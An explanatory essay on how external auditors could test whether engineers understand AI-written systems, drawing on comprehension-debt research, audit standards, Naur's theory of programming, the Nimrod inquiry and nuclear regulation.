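# How to audit whether humans understand an AI-produced system

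## What it means to audit human understanding

An audit of human understanding is a check, by someone outside an organisation, on whether the people responsible for a system know how it works. Auditors already examine accounts, factories and computer security. There is now reason to examine understanding too, because AI does much of the designing and writing of software, trained models and research results, while people prompt it, review its output and put their names to it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

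An AI-produced system is software, a model or a result that AI mostly designed or wrote. A person understands such a system if they can explain it correctly, predict what it will do and change it safely. An organisation can have complete documents and signed approvals for an AI-produced system that nobody on its staff understands.

A hypothetical company runs a large cluster of computers for training AI models. Its job scheduler, the program that decides which training job gets which machines and when, has 400 modules, and AI agents wrote most of them. Twelve engineers are responsible for about 33 modules each, and the company's records name the engineer responsible for each module.

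### Working, documented, understood

The head of that team might say that the scheduler works, that it is fully documented and that the engineers understand it. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

The scheduler works if it behaves as it should, meaning that jobs start, machines stay busy and the automated tests pass. Anyone can check this by running it, but only for the cases somebody thought to run. As the software engineer Addy Osmani points out in *Comprehension Debt* (2026), nobody can write a test for behaviour they have not thought to specify.

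An audit of documentation checks what is on file, such as design descriptions, change logs, review approvals and training records. These records can be complete and accurate even if nobody has read them. AI has made documentation very easy to produce, since the agent that wrote a module can describe it a minute later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) warns that such AI-written explanations substitute "the appearance of understanding for the real thing" and make the missing understanding harder to detect.

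Understanding is a property of particular people. Suppose one module takes machines away from a low-priority job when an urgent one arrives. An engineer understands the module if she can explain what happens to the interrupted job, predict what the module will do when two urgent jobs arrive together, and change the rule without breaking something else. She may be unable to do these things even if the module passes its tests and she approved the last change.

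Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, watched student teams build software products quickly in an entrepreneurship course. One team kept shipping features for about seven weeks, and then simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey dug further, no one on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together. This is one anecdote from one classroom, but in it the product kept working for some time after the team had stopped understanding it.

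A small veteran team can also understand an undocumented system thoroughly, and an engineer can understand a broken system well enough to explain exactly how it is broken. The result of a comprehension audit therefore does not establish whether the system is faulty or safe.

### Why writing code taught people and approving it may not

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that a program includes, besides its source code, a theory in its developers' minds of what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how it can change. Developers who wrote code by hand formed that theory as a by-product. To write the module that interrupts jobs, an engineer has to decide what happens to half-finished work, which other modules need to know, and what to do if one of them doesn't reply. Storey argues that writing even messy code leaves the developer with at least a partial mental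 model of it. A developer who accepts the same code from an AI may never form one.

Programmers only partly understood their systems before AI, too. They have long used libraries they did not fully understand and pasted in solutions from web forums, and no one person understood the whole of a large system. Storey claims that the gap between a system and people's understanding of it now grows much faster and is harder to notice.

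When a person prompts an AI to write code, the person states a goal and the AI decides the rest. Osmani notes that turning a written specification into working code takes an enormous number of implicit choices about edge cases, data structures and error handling, which no specification fully captures. The engineer who wrote the prompt may have no idea what choices the AI made.

For years, code review spread knowledge around a team, because a reviewer has to understand a change to judge it. This worked partly because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. Osmani argues that AI now produces code faster than a senior engineer can read it, and that its output is tidy and well formatted, which reviewers used to take as signs of a careful author. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), all 33 developers interviewed agreed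 that they generally understand generated code less well than their own.

There is some evidence that reviewers are reading less closely. Bodkin and colleagues analysed proposed code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Among changes with no detectable AI use, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share formally reviewed by another human held at roughly 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its early-2024 level for those changes and to 36% for changes with traceable AI use. Comments are a rough proxy for close reading, and cleaner code would also attract fewer of them. The shift may have gone further inside the labs. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

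### Comprehension debt

The resulting shortfall is called comprehension debt or cognitive debt. A February 2026 blog post by Storey brought "cognitive debt" into wide use, by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that messy code causes later. Storey uses the term for the erosion of a team's shared understanding, rather than for a problem in the code. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes a team in this state as one in which nobody can confidently explain the system or predict what a change to it will do. Some writers use "comprehension debt" for individuals and "cognitive debt" for teams, but usage is loose and an auditor can treat them as the same thing.

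*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) gives the most useful definition for an audit. It defines cognitive debt as the gap that builds up between the understanding a person or team has available and the understanding their present or future work on the software requires.

The last part of Tavantzis and colleagues' definition limits the scheduler team's debt to knowledge that its work requires and nobody has. Osmani defines the debt more broadly, as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands, so the team would have debt for every module that nobody has read, including the one that formats dates in a log file. An auditor needs the narrower measure because nobody has ever understood all of a large system. But with that measure, someone must decide what the work requires before testing starts, and the organisation under audit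 has an interest in setting a low bar. The debt can also grow suddenly without anyone forgetting anything. If the company decides to move its scheduler to a new kind of chip, the understanding it needs changes immediately.

Tavantzis and colleagues drew on 76 sources, mostly blog posts and articles by working programmers, so their account describes what practitioners report but cannot show how common the problem is. Practitioners fairly consistently report that the debt builds up while the code works and the tests pass, and that it comes to light when somebody has to change the code, explain it or repair it in a hurry. One contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Some propose tracking repair times or failed changes as warning signs, but another concedes that such metrics never measure human understanding directly, so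 an audit has to test the people themselves.

### What an external auditor does

An external auditor is an independent examiner who sees an organisation's confidential material and gives outsiders a conclusion they can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI companies should have external auditors because many key details of their systems should stay secret and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more is not enough.

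Financial auditing has the most settled vocabulary for what an auditor does. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for auditors of listed companies in the United States, defines the main procedures in its standard *AS 1105*. Auditors use four of them to test whether a company's controls work, and each is limited as a test of understanding.

| Kind of evidence | What the auditor does | On the invented scheduler | What it leaves open |
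|---|---|---|---|
| Asking (inquiry) | Seeks information from knowledgeable people | Asks an engineer whether she understands a module | She may be wrong about herself |
| Observing | Watches staff carry out a procedure | Sits in on a code review | It covers one occasion, and people act differently when watched |
| Inspecting | Examines records | Reads last month's approvals | An approval can exist without understanding |
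| Redoing (reperformance) | Carries out the procedure independently | Reviews one of those changes from scratch | The auditor now understands the change; the engineer may not |

*AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard on auditing the controls behind a company's accounts, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily give. Asking gives the least, followed by observing, inspecting and redoing. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

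The PCAOB's ranking of audit procedures does not transfer neatly to human understanding. In a financial audit, inspecting a record is better than asking because the record is a trace of the control in operation. For an AI-produced system, an approval shows only that somebody pressed a button, and a design document written by AI is not evidence of what the person who filed it understands. The auditor therefore has to ask people questions whose answers can be checked. "Do you understand this module?" gets only an opinion, while "What will this module do if it cannot save the interrupted job?" has a right or wrong answer. To mark that answer, the auditor needs an independent answer key, which comes from redoing some of the work. A good comprehension test thus combines asking, the weakest procedure on the PCAOB's list, with redoing the work, the strongest.

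Financial auditors already check people's understanding to a limited extent. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books and questions staff about their understanding of the required procedures. The auditor must also determine whether whoever performs a control is competent to do so. But someone can know the procedure for approving a scheduler change without knowing what the change does.

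An auditor can test people's understanding in four ways. In a sampled deep review, the auditor fully reconstructs a few randomly chosen parts of the system and compares the result with what the responsible people say about them. In a structured interview, the auditor asks everyone the same prepared questions and scores the answers on a scale set beforehand. In an explain-the-change challenge, a person explains a recent change that they approved, and the auditor grades the explanation against the change itself. In a prediction test, a person predicts what the system will do in a given case before anyone runs it.

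### Where practice stands

No regulator or standards body yet requires these tests of AI developers. Bodkin and colleagues looked for but did not find a published assurance regime for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) that makes continued development depend on evidence that the responsible humans understand what they are building.

Several existing standards and rules could be mistaken for audits of human understanding. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are certified under it. Its auditors check that management processes exist, but assessing what staff understand is outside their remit. Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest of these, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations. But this is a duty about design, and Bodkin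 and colleagues note that the extent of the understanding is not well specified. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make their board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that their risk management processes are adequate, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains. US banking supervisors have long-standing guidance on checking the models that banks rely on, but its 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI. Even the most demanding proposed assurance levels for AI audits include staff interviews about how processes work, but no test of what staff know about the system.

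Illinois's new AI safety act is unique in requiring an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The otherwise similar California and New York regimes do not require one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this duty to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, the developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main section. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

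The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), reads this as a move from documenting risk processes to demonstrating that they operate as intended. That improves on self-reporting, but a process can operate as intended even if the people running it don't understand the system. If the scheduler company requires a named engineer to approve every change, and one does, the process works whether or not the engineer understands the changes. The act entitles the auditor to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the state of its internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to run them. The report does not have to cover what those people, or the engineers below them, understand.

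The act's audit could cover human understanding in one way. The act requires a developer to comply with its own published safety framework, and the audit covers that obligation. If the framework included a comprehension requirement, the audit would, on a natural reading, cover that too, though the act does not require developers to include one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily committed to engaging independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing human understanding. The closest thing to a worked-out method is the proposal by Bodkin and colleagues, in which auditors choose a piece of research work, question the people behind it, who must answer without AI help, and halt releases that depend on the work if those people fail. Other industries examine people directly. Nuclear reactor operators in the United States take licensing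 exams, and pilots must meet certification standards. But the principles behind reactors and aircraft are well understood, which is much less true of trained AI models.

The procedure in the following sections therefore combines parts from research and these other industries. No regulator has endorsed it, and it has no track record as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues call the lack of real-world experience with their own version a meaningful limitation, and they describe its grading scales as immature.

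## Why understanding is harder to verify than paperwork

An auditor could check the hypothetical scheduler's paper evidence (its documents, logs, sign-offs and training records) in a day. A short script could go through all 400 modules and list those that lack a design description, a responsible engineer or an approval for their latest change. A second auditor who ran the script on the same files would get the same list. The company could hardly dispute it, because a signature is either on file or missing. Finding out whether the 12 engineers understand the modules is slower and less certain, for several reasons.

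### Working code does not show who understands it

Before AI, working code was fair evidence that its author understood it. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis calls this a control gate built into human programming, since someone who did not understand the code could not usefully change it. A reviewer can approve an AI-written change that has passed its automated tests without understanding it, and may mistakenly believe that she does.

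Several experiments have measured working code and understanding separately. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. A random half had an AI assistant that could produce the complete, correct code on request. Then, without AI, everyone took a 14-question quiz on finding errors, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

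All 26 developers with AI finished the second program, while four of the 26 without it did not, so anyone judging by the programs would have ranked the AI group higher. But the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, which is the skill an engineer needs when the scheduler breaks.

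Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Four developers had it write all the code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. Two people are too few for a general claim, and they may have been more motivated. Still, the groups differed mainly in the follow-up questions, and an auditor with only the finished code would have had little chance of telling them apart.

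The quiz came minutes after the task and covered a library, so it tested something quite different from an engineer's knowledge of a system she has maintained for a year. The assistant was GPT-4o, now an old model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to cause a greater loss of knowledge, because the user has to think less about what to ask, but they did not test this.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the scheduler, in which participants worked on an existing codebase they had not written. Fifteen graduate students received 3,818 lines of a sports web application. They spent up to 30 minutes adding a feature by hand, then up to 30 minutes adding a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After each feature, they answered eight questions about how the application worked. With Copilot, the average number of automated tests passed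 rose from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. The average comprehension score went from 52% to 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, but scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension. Another passed nine tests but got no points on the questions about what would happen if a piece of code were removed.

Fifteen people are too few to reveal a modest effect in either direction. The students also always used Copilot second, so familiarity with the application should have raised their later scores, though tiredness may have lowered them. They scored only 52% after working by hand, so writing code does not guarantee understanding the system around it. Still, the study shows that the number of tests passed, which a company would normally look at, can rise by 70% while comprehension stays the same.

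Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 first-year students three C programming exercises. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the code and 41% on questions about it straight afterwards, while students with ordinary web search scored 69% and 53%. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance on logic puzzles with AI systematically overestimated how they did later without it.

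An auditor can't infer from engineers' use of AI that they understand less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while they studied scored higher on a later test than students who could not, by about a quarter of the other group's learning gain from the session. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the trials and finds effects on unaided ability that range from clearly negative to clearly positive. In one trial of about a thousand high-school mathematics students, access to a plain GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores by 48% and lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did no detectable harm on the exam. Fan also points out that records of AI use cover what people do with the tool but not what they could do without it. The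 scheduler company may know how many lines each engineer accepted from an agent, but an auditor can't tell from that count whether she understands them.

### People misjudge their own understanding

The easiest alternative is to ask the engineers to rate their own understanding, but people are often wrong about how well they understand things, especially how things work. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to believe they can explain a mechanism in more depth than they actually can.

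In the procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned a seven-point scale for rating understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the things work, showing how each step causes the next. Then they answered a question that required a grasp of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

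Participants rated their understanding higher before they wrote explanations than after. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later researchers have found this overestimation in experts as well as novices.

One likely reason people overestimate their understanding is that they confuse knowing how to operate a thing with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. An engineer who submits jobs to the scheduler every day knows how to use it, and may mistake this for knowing how it works. Another possible reason, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. An engineer with a coding agent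 could feel this way about the whole codebase.

Most of this research concerns everyday objects. Spinellis thinks the illusion could well apply to algorithms, designs and architecture, which is plausible but an extrapolation. An auditor also can't fix the problem by having people explain something before they rate themselves. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. So an engineer who struggles to explain one module and then lowers her rating may just have become more modest in general, and her new rating is weak evidence of how well she understands that module.

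People's reports of their own understanding can vary considerably with how they are asked. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of developers who use AI agents (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), almost half of the 18 practitioners interviewed described partial or no understanding of what agents did on their computers. In a later survey of 115 practitioners, 73.0% claimed full understanding, 24.3% partial and 0.9% none. However, 62.6% of the survey respondents doubted agents' accounts of their own actions, so at least a third of respondents had such doubts while claiming full understanding.

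The interviewees and the survey respondents were different people, which may explain part of the gap. The question was also about how agents behave, not the code they wrote. But I expect some of the gap exists because interviewees had to put their understanding into words, while survey respondents only had to choose an option.

Self-ratings are sometimes accurate. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers without AI reported learning more, and they also scored higher on the quiz. Ten of the 15 students in the Copilot study said that it had not helped them understand the application, which also fits their scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, however, students with AI learned more but did not rate their knowledge any higher. The participants in these studies had little to gain by exaggerating, whereas an engineer whose employer is under audit has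 a reason to.

### The auditor may not know the right answer

An auditor can confirm that an approval exists without knowing anything about the change, but grading answers about the change requires an independent answer key. Shen and Tamkin could fix their grading scheme before the experiment because the quiz covered seven concepts from a public software library. Qiao and colleagues chose an application small enough to master, and two of them scored each written answer independently and mostly agreed.

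Nobody outside the scheduler company has read its 400 modules. Suppose an engineer tells the auditor that when an urgent job takes over some machines, the scheduler first saves the interrupted job's progress. The auditor could check the design description, but an AI wrote it and it may be wrong. If the engineer learned the answer from that description, the answer will match it even if both are wrong. A colleague asked to confirm the answer may have read the same description. The AI that wrote the module can explain it, but Spinellis warns that language models produce output that looks plausible even when it is faulty.

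The auditor can build an answer key by reconstructing the module independently or by running the scheduler on the case in question. Both take skill and time, and running the scheduler shows only what it does in that case. Answers about reasons are even harder to check. For example, the auditor may ask why the module waits 30 seconds before it takes machines away. A human author would have had a reason, even a bad one. If the AI chose the number and nobody discussed it, there may be no recorded reason for the engineer to know, and "nobody decided that" could be the best answer available.

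### Understanding fades and leaves with staff

An engineer who could explain a module in March may have forgotten much of it by September, while the design description on file remains unchanged. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students scored lower a week after the learning session, whether or not they had used AI. But Bergh and Vassar found that average recall barely fell over 48 hours, from 41% to 39% with ChatGPT and from 53% to 52% without it.

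How much engineers forget over months is less clear. Fan describes a trial in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had studied as usual. This shows a difference between the groups, but not how much either had forgotten. Engineers keep working with their systems, which should refresh some of what they know, though they have little reason to open a module that never breaks. Agents may also be changing the code, so an engineer's understanding of a module can become outdated even if she forgets nothing.

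A company can also lose understanding when an engineer leaves. If one of the 12 engineers resigns, the company can assign her 33 or so modules to a colleague by editing the list of responsible people. The list is then complete again, but the colleague may need months to learn the modules. If Naur is right that developers carry the theory of a program in their minds, some of what the departing engineer knew may have existed nowhere else.

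Understanding is also often spread over a team. One engineer may know how the scheduler interrupts a job, and another how the storage module saves its progress. Neither can say alone what happens if an interruption arrives while storage is full, but they might work it out together. An auditor who tests them separately will record two failures, but one who tests the team together may not notice that a third member knows nothing. Auditors of paperwork don't face this choice, because a document has the same contents whoever reads it.

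### Each test costs expert hours

Testing understanding fairly can take a lot of work. Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies with 186 participants before their main experiment on comprehension. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. In the third, participants found the answers to some questions by reading other questions. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, recorded screens, split the quiz over several pages and tried five versions of it before settling on 14 questions about one software library.

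Grading takes time too. Bergh and Vassar had three people mark every answer without knowing which group it came from. With 55 students, ten questions and two sittings, that comes to as many as 3,300 marks.

Researchers can at least put the same questions to every participant, but an auditor needs different questions for each scheduler module. The auditor can't safely reuse them once engineers have seen them, because the company could coach people on the answers. If an expert took two days to reconstruct a module well enough to write questions and grade the answers, all 400 modules would take 800 working days, or more than three years. Simple modules could take much less time. AI can draft questions and answers quickly, but the auditor still has to know whether those answers are right. In practice, an auditor can test only a small part of the system in depth, while a script can check the paperwork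 for all of it.

### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 shows what can happen when people rely on documents and signatures instead of knowledge. On September 2, 2006, the aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire started when leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe, according to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) by Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

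The Nimrod had a safety case, a set of documents meant to identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they cause an accident. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Review's executive summary describes how each failed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete. Hazard H73, which covered the hot pipe, was among these. The project team signed off the reports without reading them carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

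Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk, and that the crew would not have been lost. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, consultancy fees for the second Nimrod safety case alone came to more than £3 million.

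An auditor who only checked for paperwork would have found a safety case, approvals and an independent adviser. Asking the signatories what would happen if fuel reached the pipe might have shown that they had not thought it through. But the documents were also bad, and a careful reader would probably have noticed how many hazards remained open, so better document checks could have caught part of the failure. AI-written documents are likely to be tidier than the Nimrod's, which would make this kind of failure harder to spot by reading them.

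### What paperwork can still do

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but have the ministry write them in-house, make them shorter and more relevant, and call them "Risk Cases". The British armed forces still use safety cases, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. The nuclear regulator ONR gives its inspectors an appendix on the same failures.

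Writing things down can also help people understand them. Human Factors 101 quotes the judge Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Rozenblit and Keil's participants noticed the gaps in their knowledge when they had to write out how something worked. An engineer who writes her own description of a module is likely to find similar gaps and can then fill them, but she misses this exercise if an agent writes the description.

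Paper evidence is still the practical place to start. It covers every module, and a missing record is a finding that nobody can blame on a badly worded question or an engineer's bad day. The auditor also needs the records to learn who approved each change, and therefore whom to question.

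## Deciding what must be understood, by whom and with what help

Before testing anyone, the auditor should write down what the responsible people must understand, how many of them must understand each part, and what help they may use while answering. Whether an engineer passes who knows what a scheduler module is for but not how it works depends on the standard. If the auditor waits to set the standard until the answers are in, the company will argue for whichever version its engineers meet.

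The standard depends on what the work requires, so the auditor starts with the scheduler team's tasks, such as restarting the cluster after a crash, moving to new chips, or explaining to a customer why they lost a week of training.

### What someone with a program's theory can do

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) is a good starting point for a standard of understanding because it describes what someone who has the theory of a program can do. Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if they can carry it out and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

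Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. Group A had written one that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave group B the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed additions that made no use of features already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Group A's members spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but many different additions had made it ineffective.

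Group B's additions might well have passed every test, so testing the code might not have revealed the group's lack of understanding. But this is only one story, which Naur either heard from people involved or experienced himself, and better documentation might have helped more than he allows.

Naur concluded that a programmer's knowledge goes beyond the documents in at least three ways. She can explain what each part of the program handles in the world and where the program deals with any relevant fact. She can justify each part. She can also respond constructively to a request for change, because she sees how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

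For AI-written code, the auditor should ask for a slightly different kind of justification. An engineer may have no reason to report for an agent's choice, such as the 30-second wait, but she can still say whether 30 seconds is acceptable and what would go wrong with five seconds or five minutes.

Naur also held that re-establishing a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". Taken literally, this would mean that nobody can come to understand a module from an agent's code and notes, since no person ever had its theory. But Naur also says that attempts are costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original and fails to match the code. An AI-written module has no original human theory to recover, so the auditor only needs to know whether the engineer's theory matches what the module does. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*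 (2026) concludes from Naur's view that carrying the theory remains entirely the programmer's job when agents write the code.

### Four levels of understanding

Naur's list of abilities does not single out failures, which matter a great deal to anyone who runs a system. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) lists evidence of comprehension that includes predicting how a system behaves on unfamiliar inputs and telling its essential behaviours from its incidental ones. Combining the two lists gives four levels that an auditor can test.

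| Level | What the person can do | Example question about the module that interrupts jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Say what the module is for, who depends on it and what it leaves to other modules | Which jobs may it interrupt, and which must it leave alone? |
| Mechanism | Trace how the module works step by step, and say why those steps are acceptable | What happens between the arrival of an urgent job and the release of the machines? |
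| Failure modes | Say how the module can go wrong, how anyone would notice and what to do first | What would users see if two urgent jobs claimed the same machine? |
| Safe modification | Say where a change belongs, what else it affects, and how to check and undo it | Interrupted jobs must now resume within an hour. What has to change, and what could break? |

Nobody has validated these four levels as a scale, and people do not always acquire them in order. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 students on websites they had just built with AI. Students who had used a coding agent were worse at recalling what their code contained and at stating its purpose than students who had written more of the code themselves. They did not do clearly worse on questions about what would happen if a piece of the code changed, perhaps because those questions showed them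 the piece. An auditor should therefore score each level separately, because a single total could hide the fact that an engineer can trace code on a screen but does not know what it is for.

Developers disagree about how much of their systems they need to understand. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who is "not shipping code I don't understand" and another who no longer reads most code. Each could be a sensible policy for some code. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues accept shallower understanding of short-lived prototypes, and want strong human ownership of code that handles payments, logins or the deletion of data. The auditor can likewise ask how much harm each module could do and how hard that harm would be to undo.

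### The intelligent customer

Even for a critical module, the engineer may not need to be able to write it herself. British nuclear regulation has dealt with a similar question. Companies that run nuclear sites may buy design and analysis from contractors, but they keep the legal responsibility for safety. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, expects these companies to be "intelligent customers". An intelligent customer knows when it needs outside work, can specify and set standards for that work, supervises it, and can review and accept the result.

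According to ONR, when a contractor prepares a safety case, the site operator's staff must know enough to understand the analysis's limitations and its implications for their site, to question and challenge the contractor, and to lead the presentation of the argument. They need not be able to do the detailed analysis themselves. Inspectors consider whether the operator can explain how it derived the specification and how it judged the finished work to be good enough. The operator may vary the depth of its oversight with the safety risk.

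Under this standard, an engineer must know the limits of the module that interrupts jobs, be able to challenge the agent's account of it, and personally defend the module to the auditor, but she need not be able to write it.

However, a human contractor has staff who understand the work, and the customer can phone them, just as group B could ask group A. ONR expects the operator to make sure that these people have suitable qualifications and experience. When an AI agent's session ends, there may be nobody who understands the module it wrote. A company that gets its code from AI therefore needs more understanding in-house than ONR's minimum, at least where a failure would be serious. The ONR guide covers the capability of organisations and has no tests for individuals, so an auditor can use its threshold but has to find the tests elsewhere.

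### Whether tests and proofs can replace understanding

Some engineers would say that nobody needs to understand code that a machine can check. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a practitioner who argues that developers don't need to trust an AI's output because they can check it against the specification. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) disputes Naur directly, arguing that the theory of a program must be kept outside coding agents, which remember nothing between sessions, and that code is the main place for it. People can run and verify a theory in code, but not one in a programmer's head.

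This objection is strongest when there is a machine-checked proof. A specification states precisely what the code must do, and a proof, unlike a test, covers every case within it. A checking program verifies each step. Suppose an agent writes the module that sorts waiting jobs by priority and proves that the output contains exactly the jobs in the input, in order of priority, with the oldest first among equals. That short specification covers nearly everything anyone wants from sorting. Unless the module becomes too slow, nobody needs to know which sorting method the agent chose, and the auditor can drop the mechanism level for that module.

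Most of the scheduler is harder to specify. Suppose the agent proves that the scheduler never gives one machine to two jobs at once. A scheduler that never starts any job would satisfy that specification. The company could add that every job must eventually start, but a scheduler that starts urgent jobs a month late would satisfy both requirements. To notice what the requirements leave out, somebody has to know what the scheduler is for. Naur argues more generally that only someone who understands the world outside a program can decide which parts of that world are relevant to it.

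Proofs also rest on assumptions. This one might assume that when a machine stops responding, it has also stopped running its job. If the machine is still running that job when the scheduler assigns it a new one, the guarantee fails. An engineer who knows about the proof but not its assumptions may rule out the true cause of the fault, believing the proof makes it impossible.

The checker also can't tell whether the specification means what the company wanted. A practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review points out that people often don't write what they mean, and that language models fill the ambiguity with assumptions. If an AI translates an English request into a formal specification, it may include such an assumption, and the checker will still accept the proof.

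If a module has a good proof, the engineer therefore needs to understand the specification rather than the code. The auditor can ask the engineer what the proof guarantees, what it assumes, and what harmful behaviour it would still allow. Passing tests reduces what the engineer must understand by less than a proof does, because the engineer also needs to know which important cases nobody has tested. Proofs help much less with trained models, since nobody can yet completely specify how such a model should behave.

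### One person, several or the whole team

The scheduler company names one responsible engineer for each module. This takes little effort, and everyone knows whom to call. Some practitioners ask for no more than that. In Tavantzis and colleagues' review, one practitioner proposes that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes live. Another wants a quarterly audit that checks whether two engineers can explain each frequently changed file.

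If a team relies on one person to understand a module, she may resign, fall ill or be on a plane when it breaks. Software engineers measure this risk with the truck factor, the number of developers who would have to leave (or get hit by a truck) before a project is in serious trouble. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes a widely used algorithm for estimating it. The algorithm identifies the experts on each file from who wrote it, then repeatedly removes the developer who is an expert on the most files until more than half of the files have no expert. The number of developers removed is the estimated truck factor.

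*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) applied this method to 133 popular software projects and found that about two-thirds had a truck factor of two or less. In a follow-up survey, developers of 24 projects (39%) agreed that their project would be in trouble without the people the method had identified. But two projects had already lost those people and survived. Open-source projects may recover more easily than a company would, since research cited in *Myth* (2024) found that developers who abandon a project have a 35% to 55% chance of coming back.

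Wheeler argues that AI has made the truck factor meaningless, because records of who merged a module no longer show who understands it. On this view, giving more weight to longer reviews or larger edits would not help, because the records lack that information. This probably goes too far, since an engineer who merged a module is still more likely to have read it than one who has never opened it. The paper presents no new data, but it makes a testable prediction that teams with a healthy truck factor but poor measured comprehension will have trouble resolving incidents that the truck factor gave no reason to expect.

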